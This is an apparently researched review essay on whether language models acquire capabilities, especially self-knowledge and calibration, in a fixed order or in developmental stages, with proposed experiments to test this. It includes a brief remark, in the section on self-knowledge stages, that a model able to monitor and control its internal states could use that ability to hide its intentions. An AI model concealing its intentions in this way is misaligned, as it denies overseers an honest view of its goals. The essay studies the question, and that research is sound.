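Researchers could combine most of these tests by training two copies of one model. One copy would be trained on ordinary text that includes the birthdays of 200 little-known people, and the other on text about the same people without their birthdays. Before answering each question, each copy would choose whether to bet that it could give the date. Both copies would get the same questions and would have seen the same names in training, so neither how hard a question looks nor how familiar a name is could explain a difference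 in their bets. If the first copy bet on the dates it could reproduce and declined to bet on the ones it had failed to learn, while the second declined every bet, their bets would reflect what each had learned.

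## Do models acquire capabilities in a fixed order?

Self-knowledge is one of many capabilities that a model may gain during training and that may improve from one model to the next. If models always gained capabilities in the same order, developers could predict a model's next capability from the ones it already has. But people who describe such an order may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that all models learn capabilities in the same order during training. For example, every model might learn to copy a word before it learns to translate one. Another claim, about finished models, is that a strong model passes every test that a weaker model passes. The boldest claim is that earlier capabilities are prerequisites, so a model cannot gain a later one without them. Only prerequisites make the order a series of stages, because a stage cannot be skipped and later stages depend on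 it.

Capabilities can appear in a regular order without being prerequisites for one another. A model will almost certainly learn the capital of France before it learns Adam Kalai's birthday, because the capital appears far more often in its training text. Any model that knows the birthday will probably know the capital too. But knowing the capital doesn't help a model learn the birthday, and a model whose training text never mentioned Paris could still learn the birthday.

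### The Guttman scale

Social scientists use the Guttman scale as a standard way to check whether a set of tests has a strict order. On this scale, passing a hard test implies passing all the easier ones. If four tests form a perfect scale, a total score of three means the test-taker passed the three easiest. The table shows invented results for five models, with the tests running from easiest to hardest.

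| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| W | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| X | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Y | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Z | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Only Z breaks the pattern, since it passes test 3 but fails test 2. The number of errors is the smallest number of results that would have to change for every model to fit. Turning Z's failure on test 2 into a pass would be enough, so there is one error among 5 × 4 = 20 results:

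coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − errors ÷ results = 1 − 1/20 = 0.95

*Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* gives Guttman's own benchmark as 0.9, so these tests would qualify as a scale.

However, much of a high coefficient can come from some tests being easier than others. In the table, guessing the most common result on each test (pass, pass, pass, fail) for every model gets 16 of the 20 results right, or 0.80. The scale adds 0.15 of the remaining 0.20, and this ratio, 0.75, is called the coefficient of scalability. In CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, which covers ten people and five questions, the coefficient of reproducibility is 0.90, but guessing the most common answers gives 0.60.

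Two unrelated tests can pass Guttman's benchmark. Suppose 60% of models pass one test and 40% pass the other, and passing one makes no difference to the chance of passing the other. Then 40% × 40% = 16% of models fail the easier test and pass the harder one. That is 16 errors in every 200 results, so the coefficient is 0.92. If the pass rates were 95% and 5%, only one model in 400 would be out of order, and the coefficient would be 0.999. Goodman, in *Simple Statistical Methods for Scalogram Analysis*, developed ways to test whether a coefficient is higher than unrelated tests would produce.

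*Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* reports a simulation in which the coefficient also depended on how much the tests varied in difficulty and how much the test-takers varied in ability. A researcher who combined a weak model from 2019 with the strongest models of 2026 could therefore get a nearly perfect scale from almost any set of tests. A fairer check would compare models of similar strength on tests of similar difficulty.

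### The order of learning during training

The most detailed evidence about order within training comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* by Liu, Sun and colleagues (April 2026). Their "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis" is that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills coming before the combinations built from them. They wrote 91 small tasks, of which 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

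The researchers used nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved during pretraining. They tested about 20 copies of each model and noted when it first exceeded a fixed accuracy on each task. The models first learned to copy text and work out simple pronouns. They then learned to change letter case, produce word forms such as plurals, and translate, in that order. Harder tasks and many of the combinations came last.

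The models acquired capabilities in a similar order. With the threshold set at 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs, which include a tenth model, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.87 even between Amber, which was trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, which was trained on a mixture with much more code.

This agreement depends on what counts as having learned a task. When Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed accuracy threshold with a fraction of each model's own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for one pair it was below 0.1. They argue that the relative threshold is misleading because a weak model can reach half of its own best score while still being bad at the task. That is reasonable, but under a fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learned tie for last in its order,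 so two models can agree partly because both failed to learn the same tasks. Some of the 0.81 correlation may therefore reflect which tasks are hard rather than when models learn them.

### Do simple skills have to come first?

The researchers built the combined tasks themselves, so they knew which simple skills each one required. In 54 of the 76 cases they report, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases a model could do the combined task before it could do one of the parts, and in three cases before it could do either.

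If the parts were strict prerequisites, these 22 exceptions should not exist. But some may result from how the tests were designed. The three strongest exceptions all involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined versions used single words, which may be easier. Some combined tasks also allow a shortcut. A model asked for the first letter of "hello" in Spanish can answer "h" without translating, because "hola" starts with the same letter.

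The 54 regular cases also don't establish that the parts are prerequisites, because a task with more steps gives a model more chances to go wrong. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time will get both right only about 72% of the time, so it will reach an 80% threshold later on the combined task than on either step. That would happen whether or not learning the steps separately helped it learn the combination.

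Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would rise during training without testing the model on that task. They recorded the model's internal activity on each task and assumed that tasks with similar activity would have similar learning curves. They held out each of 26 combined tasks in turn, and the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² here measures how closely the predicted curve matches the shape of the real one, with 1 being a perfect match. It doesn't measure errors in the curve's height, which averaged 7 to 20 percentage points.

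The predictions relied heavily on other combined tasks. For instance, a model's progress in writing plurals in capitals could help predict its progress in writing "-ing" forms in capitals. When the researchers based predictions only on simple tasks, the average error in height grew by 13.5 points, so knowing when a model had learned the separate skills was not enough to predict when it could combine them. The researchers also left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, most of which involved spelling words backwards, so they did not test the method on the skills that these models failed to learn.

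Testing whether one skill is a prerequisite for another requires intervening in training. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen and others, who link skill A to skill B if training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. Such a link shows that A helps, but a model might still learn B without it. A stricter test would remove the examples that teach A from the training text and check that the model lacks A. If the model learned B anyway, A would not be a prerequisite.

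### Changing the order of the training text

Models might learn capabilities in a regular order simply because of the order in which they see their training text. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested the effect of this order by training small Pythia models, with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same passages arranged differently. One order was random. The others sorted passages by how early in life people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. The researchers trained the largest model on only two of these orders.

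The researchers took 14 measurements of each model's weights at many points in training, then used a statistical method to group these points into five phases. The models passed through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of the training text, but the order affected how long they spent in each. For example, sorting the text by word frequency kept models in one of the earlier phases for longer.

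These phases describe statistical properties of the weights, such as their overall size, and the method doesn't link any phase to a capability. Elgaar and Amiri chose five phases to match an earlier study, and fitted the shared sequence to runs of the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters. The sequence might be different in a model a thousand times larger.

The order of the text did affect some capabilities, so models can evidently go through the same phases and end up with different skills. At the end of training, models of up to 410 million parameters were about nine percentage points better at one kind of question grammar if their text had been sorted by verb variety rather than randomly ordered. Sorting by word frequency made models about 14 points worse at handling certain quantifiers.

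Models can also lose skills during training. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) tested ten small models on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast throughout one pass over their training text. Among the models they trained themselves, 27% of the learning curves never settled or ended lower than they had been earlier, compared with 22% for Pythia models. An order based on when a model first passes a test would miss these reversals. Missing reversals made little difference in Liu and colleagues' study, where the average correlation was still 0.79 when a model had to stay above the threshold at three consecutive checkpoints.

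### Are sudden jumps real?

Saying that a model acquired a capability when its score passed a threshold makes most sense if the capability appears suddenly. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that different scoring methods have led them to opposite conclusions.

The argument that jumps are artefacts of scoring rests on arithmetic. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and only an exact match counts. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. The model appears to go from near failure to near mastery, but a score that gave credit for each correct token would show steady improvement.

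But a smooth curve can also hide real jumps. Liu and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti and others, who found frequent breakthroughs that don't show up in a model's average error. They also cite a theory from Michaud and others in which a model learns many small skills, each abruptly, and the combined progress looks smooth. Whether progress seems sudden therefore depends on how finely researchers divide the skills as well as how they score them.

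Scoring can also affect which skill seems to come first. Liu and colleagues required exact matches on every task, which puts tasks with long answers at a disadvantage. Giving the first letter of "bonjour" takes one correct token, while spelling the word backwards may take several. A model could be making similar progress on both and still reach the accuracy threshold much earlier on the first-letter task.

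### One number for each model

The simplest way to compare finished models is to assume that they differ in a single overall ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which some models underestimated when judging themselves, makes this assumption. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and tests on a common scale. Epoch AI explains that one test is not enough because it can't separate bad models from very bad ones, which both score 0%, or good models from very good ones, which both score 100%. Combining about 40 tests of different difficulty made it possible to compare about 200 models, even when they had not taken the same tests.

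According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula implies that a model with a higher index should do better on every test, but it does not give the tests a fixed order of difficulty, as a Guttman scale would. The table shows expected scores on two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

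| Model's index | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is the harder test for a model with an index of 140 but the easier one for a model at 150. The index also predicts only a model's expected scores, so a stronger model can still score lower than a weaker one on some tests.

A single index describes models better when different tests agree more strongly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. These correlations are high, but they leave room for models with uneven skills. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, and a highly specialised model can have a low general index despite being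 very good at its speciality.

### One ability or several?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models' test scores differ beyond general ability. The weighted combination of tests that best explained the variation between models captured about half of it, and all the main tests had positive weights. A second combination explained much less and was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weight to tests in which models act as agents and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest on it and GPT-5 scored lowest, hence the name "Claudiness".

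The article offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that do everything. Scores would rise together in either world. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, strong models pass the tests that weaker models pass because their developers worked on each ability, and no ability has to depend on another.

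Researchers disagree about how many distinct abilities models have. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 39 models and 14 tests and found that scores were strongly positively correlated, the pattern that psychologists call general intelligence in people. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a project that rates the difficulty of test questions, contrasts an analysis that found one ability with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Liu and colleagues cite another that found eight. The blog attributes the disagreement to changes in the available models and to test sets that cover too few kinds of task.

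A single general ability may also be a stand-in for model size. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Kearns argues that model size has a similar effect among language models, since larger models do better on nearly everything. In test results from a public leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor seemed to reflect little more than the number of parameters. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and these influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared. The statistical model also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a rival method did.

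Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found another problem in results for more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. Answers to some questions were related in ways that the models' general abilities did not explain. Most methods of estimating ability, and any test for a Guttman scale, treat each question as separate evidence. If several questions are versions of one another, a model that fails one will tend to fail them all, so a pattern can look better supported than it is.

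*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* comes closest to testing for prerequisites. It covers more than 1,500 models and six tests from the leaderboard. Many of these models are modified versions of the same pretrained model and share its strengths, so the analysis accounts for the original model. It found that general problem-solving influences the ability to follow instructions, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning.

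The chain suggests that better instruction-following tends to raise mathematics scores, but not that it is a prerequisite for being good at mathematics. The link might even come from the test, if models lose marks for correct answers in the wrong format. The analysis also infers causes from the scores of finished models, so it would be more convincing if training a model to follow instructions better improved its mathematics as predicted.

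### Passing hard tests and failing easy ones

Models often fail at tasks that people find easy. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in its time, could not count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) call it "ability inversion" when a model looks strong on advanced tasks but is unreliable on basic ones, such as counting or applying a simple rule to symbols.

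The pattern extends to models that process images. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues tested more than 200 such models on 12 kinds of knowledge taken from research on child development. One was object permanence, the understanding, acquired in infancy, that a hidden object still exists. The models did worse on abilities that develop early in children than on those that develop later, and larger models had less of an advantage on the early ones.

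These failures on tasks that people find easy are stronger evidence against the claim that models follow the human order than against the claim that they share an order at all. If every model found graduate-level chemistry easier than object permanence, they would still share an order, but it would differ from the human one. To show that models share no strict order, researchers need two models that each pass a test the other fails. The different strengths of Claude and GPT models are a mild example.

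Ability inversion, where a model has a complex ability but lacks a simpler one that humans acquire first, is evidence against the idea that human prerequisites apply to models. If children need object permanence before they can reason about more complicated physical situations, a model that can do this reasoning without it must reach its answers in a different way. But it is hard to show that the model lacks the simpler ability, because it may only have failed a particular test of it.

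Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Babbling to Fluency*, sorted language tests into three stages of human development, covering ages 0 to 6, 6 to 12 and over 12, and gave them to 15 models released between 2019 and 2024. If the stages applied to models, those that did well on the tests for the oldest group should have done well on the others. The results did not fit this pattern. Most models did at least as well on the complex grammar of the middle stage as on the tests for young children. Google's Gemma 2 did well on many tasks but worse than other models on an early-stage one, choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

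But a version of Gemma 2 with additional training excelled at that task. T5, an older Google model, had done badly at understanding single words, but a version with additional training excelled. The original models may have had much of the necessary knowledge but been unable to show it in the form the test required. Yang and colleagues think differences in training text explain the results better than human development does.

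Liu and colleagues cite a study by Mishra and others in which a model learned mathematical skills in an order similar to that of a school curriculum, although it was trained on text in random order. Schools teach addition before algebra partly because algebra uses addition, and knowing addition may also help a model learn algebra. A similar order could also arise just because simple sums are more common in text and take fewer steps.

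### Assigning human stages to models

Fang and colleagues arrange 14 capabilities in three layers, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom, language and reasoning in the middle, and planning and metacognition at the top. They based the layers on the order in which people develop these capabilities and on which ones seem to support others. They do not claim that models develop in the same way, and they acknowledge that building the scheme did not test its dependencies. The layers are hypotheses to test, and ability inversion already casts doubt on some of them.

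Other researchers have applied theories of adult development. In the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory, people come to make sense of their experience in increasingly complex ways. At stage 2 they are guided by their own needs, at stage 3 by what others expect, and at stage 4 by values they have worked out for themselves. At stage 5, which few adults reach, they can weigh several value systems against one another.

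In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (May 2026), Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco had 29 models complete 20 sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...". Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies by developmental stage. It placed GPT-3.5 Turbo at stage 2 and most of the leading models at stage 4 or between 4 and 5. Ratings rose with release date, and release date and model size together accounted for about 70% of the variation.

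Xiao and colleagues describe the ratings as a property of the text, not as evidence that AI systems are growing up. One reason for caution is that a single model did all the rating in this experiment, with no human check. When the researchers had people and models rate replies from 83 human volunteers, the human and model ratings matched on the exact stage only 46% of the time. The three human raters all agreed with one another on only 23 of the volunteers.

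The trend also comes from comparing separate models rather than following one model as it develops. Newer models differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo in their training text and in the style their developers preferred. A model that has learned to write balanced, reflective answers will get a high rating whatever else it can do.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from another of the researchers' own experiments, in which they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to complete the sentences as 23 different characters, whose stages ranged from 2 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 identified the intended stage every time. Gemini could write convincingly at each stage on request, so the stage of a model's text depends at least partly on the prompt.

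## Does self-knowledge develop in stages?

Kegan's stages concern how people make sense of their experience in general, while other schemes rank forms of self-knowledge from crude to advanced. If models moved through such a ranking in order, developers could use the tests a model passes to predict which kind of self-assessment it would learn next. That warning might be useful because, as Ackerman points out, an agent able to monitor and control its internal states could use that ability to hide its intentions.

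### The four stages of competence

The best-known ranking describes how people learn a skill. A new driver may not realise how badly they drive, but after a few lessons they do. Later they drive well as long as they concentrate, and eventually they can drive home while thinking about something else.

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, applied these stages to language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models from OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek on programming questions, school maths or common-sense reasoning, rewarding only correct final answers. During training, they tracked each model's accuracy and how much reasoning it wrote before answering.

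| Stage | In a person | In the models |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious incompetence | Bad at the task and unaware of it | Wrong answers without reasoning |
| Conscious incompetence | Still bad, but aware of it and trying | More reasoning, but no gain in accuracy yet |
| Conscious competence | Succeeds with effort | Accuracy rises to its peak, and reasoning stops getting longer |
| Unconscious competence | Succeeds without conscious effort | Accuracy holds while reasoning gets shorter |

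Nothing in the right-hand column measures awareness. The researchers never asked a model how likely it was to succeed, so they could not tell whether a failing model knew it was failing. The length of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for asking. In Barkan and colleagues' software tasks, Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, even on tasks they eventually failed. Singh, Singha and colleagues accept that reasoning length is only a surface sign, and call their use of the stages "interpretive rather than diagnostic".

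Damani and colleagues recorded stated confidence during this kind of training, and their result does not fit the stages. When they rewarded a small Qwen model only for right answers, it became more competent, but its stated confidence did not become a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

The final stage has more support, since the trained models stayed accurate when the researchers switched off written reasoning. However, once the reasoning began to shorten, the models quickly got worse at the two subjects left out of their training. Shorter reasoning may therefore mean that a model is specialising and losing other skills, which is not what people usually mean by mastery.

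### Lists of levels

The results of Wang's MIRROR, which has four levels, don't establish that models reach those levels in order. The models knew something about their strengths in single subjects, but did badly at judging tasks that combined two subjects and at deciding when to hand work over. If every model fails both of these tests, the results can't show which test models would pass first, because that would take models that pass one and fail the other.

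Researchers also rank self-knowledge differently. Fang and colleagues put metacognition in their top layer, above perception and memory. Burnell and colleagues list it with perception and memory among eight basic building blocks, and treat only problem solving and social cognition as combinations of these. Oliveira divides self-assessment into five separate measures and warns that they are not a validated scale of metacognition.

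Researchers can rank levels of self-knowledge from simple to advanced without knowing whether models reach them in that order. They need evidence of that order before they can call the levels stages of development.

### ADeLe's scale of knowns and unknowns

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") has the most carefully defined levels. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026) introduced the method. ADeLe rates test questions on 18 scales by how much they demand of whoever answers. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. One of the ability scales, "Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns", rates how hard it is to tell whether one knows the answer.

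The scales run from 0 to 5, and the top level includes anything harder. A written guide gives three examples for each level. These come from the scale for knowns and unknowns:

| Level | Example, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Name Taylor Swift's maternal grandmother |
| 1 | State exactly how many hairs Barack Obama had on a certain morning |
| 2 | Explain how to make gold by boiling blonde hair and bronze |
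| 3 | Pick out the facts in a passage on the American Civil War that you could confirm without research |
| 4 | Decide which illnesses you can rule out for a patient with fever, fatigue and joint pain |
| 5 | Work out your chance of winning a certain poker hand against five opponents |

GPT-4o used the guide to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then resolved their disagreements. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's agreement with the group's final ratings on this scale was 0.81, on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good.

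To measure a model's ability on a scale, the researchers keep only questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other, so that a failure is less likely to come from some other demand. They then fit a falling curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level 4 questions right. For the scale of knowns and unknowns, about 2,900 questions qualified, but only 22 were at level 1 and 61 at level 5.

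The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, all now out of date. On this scale, success fell steeply as the level rose, typically crossing 50% at around level 3 or 4, and the curves differed little between models. The ratings were also useful for predicting which questions a model would get right. For each model, the researchers trained a program to do this using only the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy each question was to guess. The programs had an average AUROC of 0.84, or 0.75 on benchmarks left out of their training. Scrambling the ratings for knowns and unknowns harmed the predictions more than scrambling those for any other scale.

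ADeLe marks a model's answers but not its judgement of them, so this does not show that models succeed largely because they know their own limits. A model could correctly calculate the chance of winning the poker hand and still be just as sure of all its wrong answers. The guide includes an example that would test self-assessment, in which a model does a sum and then judges whether it got the sum right. A wrong answer that the model recognised as wrong would earn full credit, but the benchmarks do not award credit this way.

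The levels also reflect what people find hard. The question about Taylor Swift's grandmother is at level 0 because a person can tell at once whether they know her name. Adam Kalai's birthday should be at level 0 for the same reason, but DeepSeek-V3 invented three different dates, so recognizing the gap in its knowledge was evidently not easy for the model.

Part of the order is built into the method, because the fitted curve can only fall as the level rises, so no model can appear better at level 4 than at level 3. The curves fit the results well on most scales, so the ratings seem to track difficulty. But a model may find level 4 questions harder without needing anything it learned from level 3.

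### Evidence for and against a sequence

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were usually better calibrated, which fits the idea that self-assessment appears as models become more capable. But calibration improved gradually, with no point at which a new kind of self-assessment appeared, and the models had only been pretrained.

Barkan and colleagues tested models that had also been through post-training. Discrimination appeared to improve with capability in the Claude family, but not in the GPT or Llama families. If self-assessment came automatically at a certain level of skill, it should have improved in all three.

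A few researchers have tracked two abilities during a single model's training, which is a more direct way to find the order in which they develop than comparing finished models. Atkinson and colleagues' model learned to make choices that matched its intended preferences before it could describe those preferences accurately. That order was almost inevitable, because a model cannot accurately describe a preference it has not yet learned. Rubin and colleagues' probe could locate a disturbance in OLMo 3's activity long before the model could report it. But the probe also worked on untrained networks, so it was not detecting an ability the model had acquired.

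Yax and colleagues' results suggest a less obvious order, in which models learn to recognize how consistent their own outputs are before they learn to judge their accuracy. The researchers inferred this order from what carried over to new subjects, not from tests at successive points in training. The results also don't show whether judging accuracy depends on recognizing consistency. In arithmetic, where Qwen3.5-9B's confidence followed accuracy more closely, the model must also have used some other information.

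Ackerman's games provide some evidence against a single sequence of stages. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved its team's score in the Delegate Game, whereas GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the clearest successes in the Second Chance Game. If the two games tested earlier and later stages of one sequence, every model that passed the harder game should also have passed the easier one.

This conflict is weaker than it looks, because Ackerman could not run every check on every model, and the team's score also depends on habits such as a reluctance to pass. With some exceptions, newer models also did better in the Delegate Game, as we would expect if self-knowledge developed gradually.

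In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, were generally the best at detecting injected concepts, but the trend across models was again uneven and depended on post-training. Gemma 3 27B likewise detected far more injections after researchers removed its tendency to refuse requests, so anyone who tested only the chat version might have concluded that Gemma had barely begun to develop the ability.

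Models can also get worse at judging what they know during training, as GPT-4 lost some of its calibration during reinforcement learning. If models can reach a stage and then regress, a researcher who tests only finished models may wrongly conclude that they skipped that stage.

### An experiment that could find stages

Researchers usually test one or two kinds of self-assessment at a time, and different studies use different models. To learn whether self-knowledge develops in stages, they would need to give several tests to the same models at many points in training. Some developers of open models publish copies saved during training, so researchers could do this without training new models.

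Separate tests could check whether a model's confidence follows the consistency of its answers, whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, whether it can predict its success before answering, and whether it declines the questions it would get wrong. Models tend to get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones as their skill rises, so researchers should test each copy of the model on questions it gets right about half the time. Otherwise, later copies might pass more tests just because they know more.

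The next step would be to count the copies that pass a harder test but fail an easier one, as on a Guttman scale. Suppose researchers test one copy from each of 80 training runs, and 60% pass the easier test and 40% pass the harder one. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 13 copies would pass only the harder test (80 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the harder ability required the easier one, only testing errors could produce this pattern. If each of the 32 copies that passed the harder test had a 5% chance of wrongly failing the easier one, about two would do so (32 × 0.05).

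A count near two would be good evidence of an order but not of dependence, because both abilities might simply improve with more training. To test for dependence, the researchers would have to remove the earlier ability and see whether the later one fails. Ferrando and colleagues did something similar. When they removed the influence of Gemma 2 2B's unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer far less often. A full test would also require removing the later ability to see whether the earlier one survives.

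| Explanation | Result of removing the earlier ability | Result of removing the later ability |
|---|---|---|
| The later ability depends on the earlier one | Both fail | Only the later one fails |
| The abilities are separate | Only the earlier one fails | Only the later one fails |
| The removal damages something both abilities need | Both fail | Both fail |

As a control, the researchers should make a random change of the same size and confirm that it leaves both abilities intact. They should also check that the model still answers ordinary questions as well as before.

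Even a clear result would apply only to the finished model. An early form of self-assessment could help a model learn a later one and then become unnecessary. Written reasoning may have played a similar role in Singh, Singha and colleagues' experiment, since the models no longer needed it once they had learned the task.

To test whether an earlier ability is necessary for a later one, researchers would have to block the earlier ability throughout training, for example by repeatedly removing the internal signal it relies on. The network might store the same information in another form, so they would need to keep checking that the ability was absent. If the later ability still appeared, the earlier one would not be a necessary stage, even if it always came first in ordinary training.
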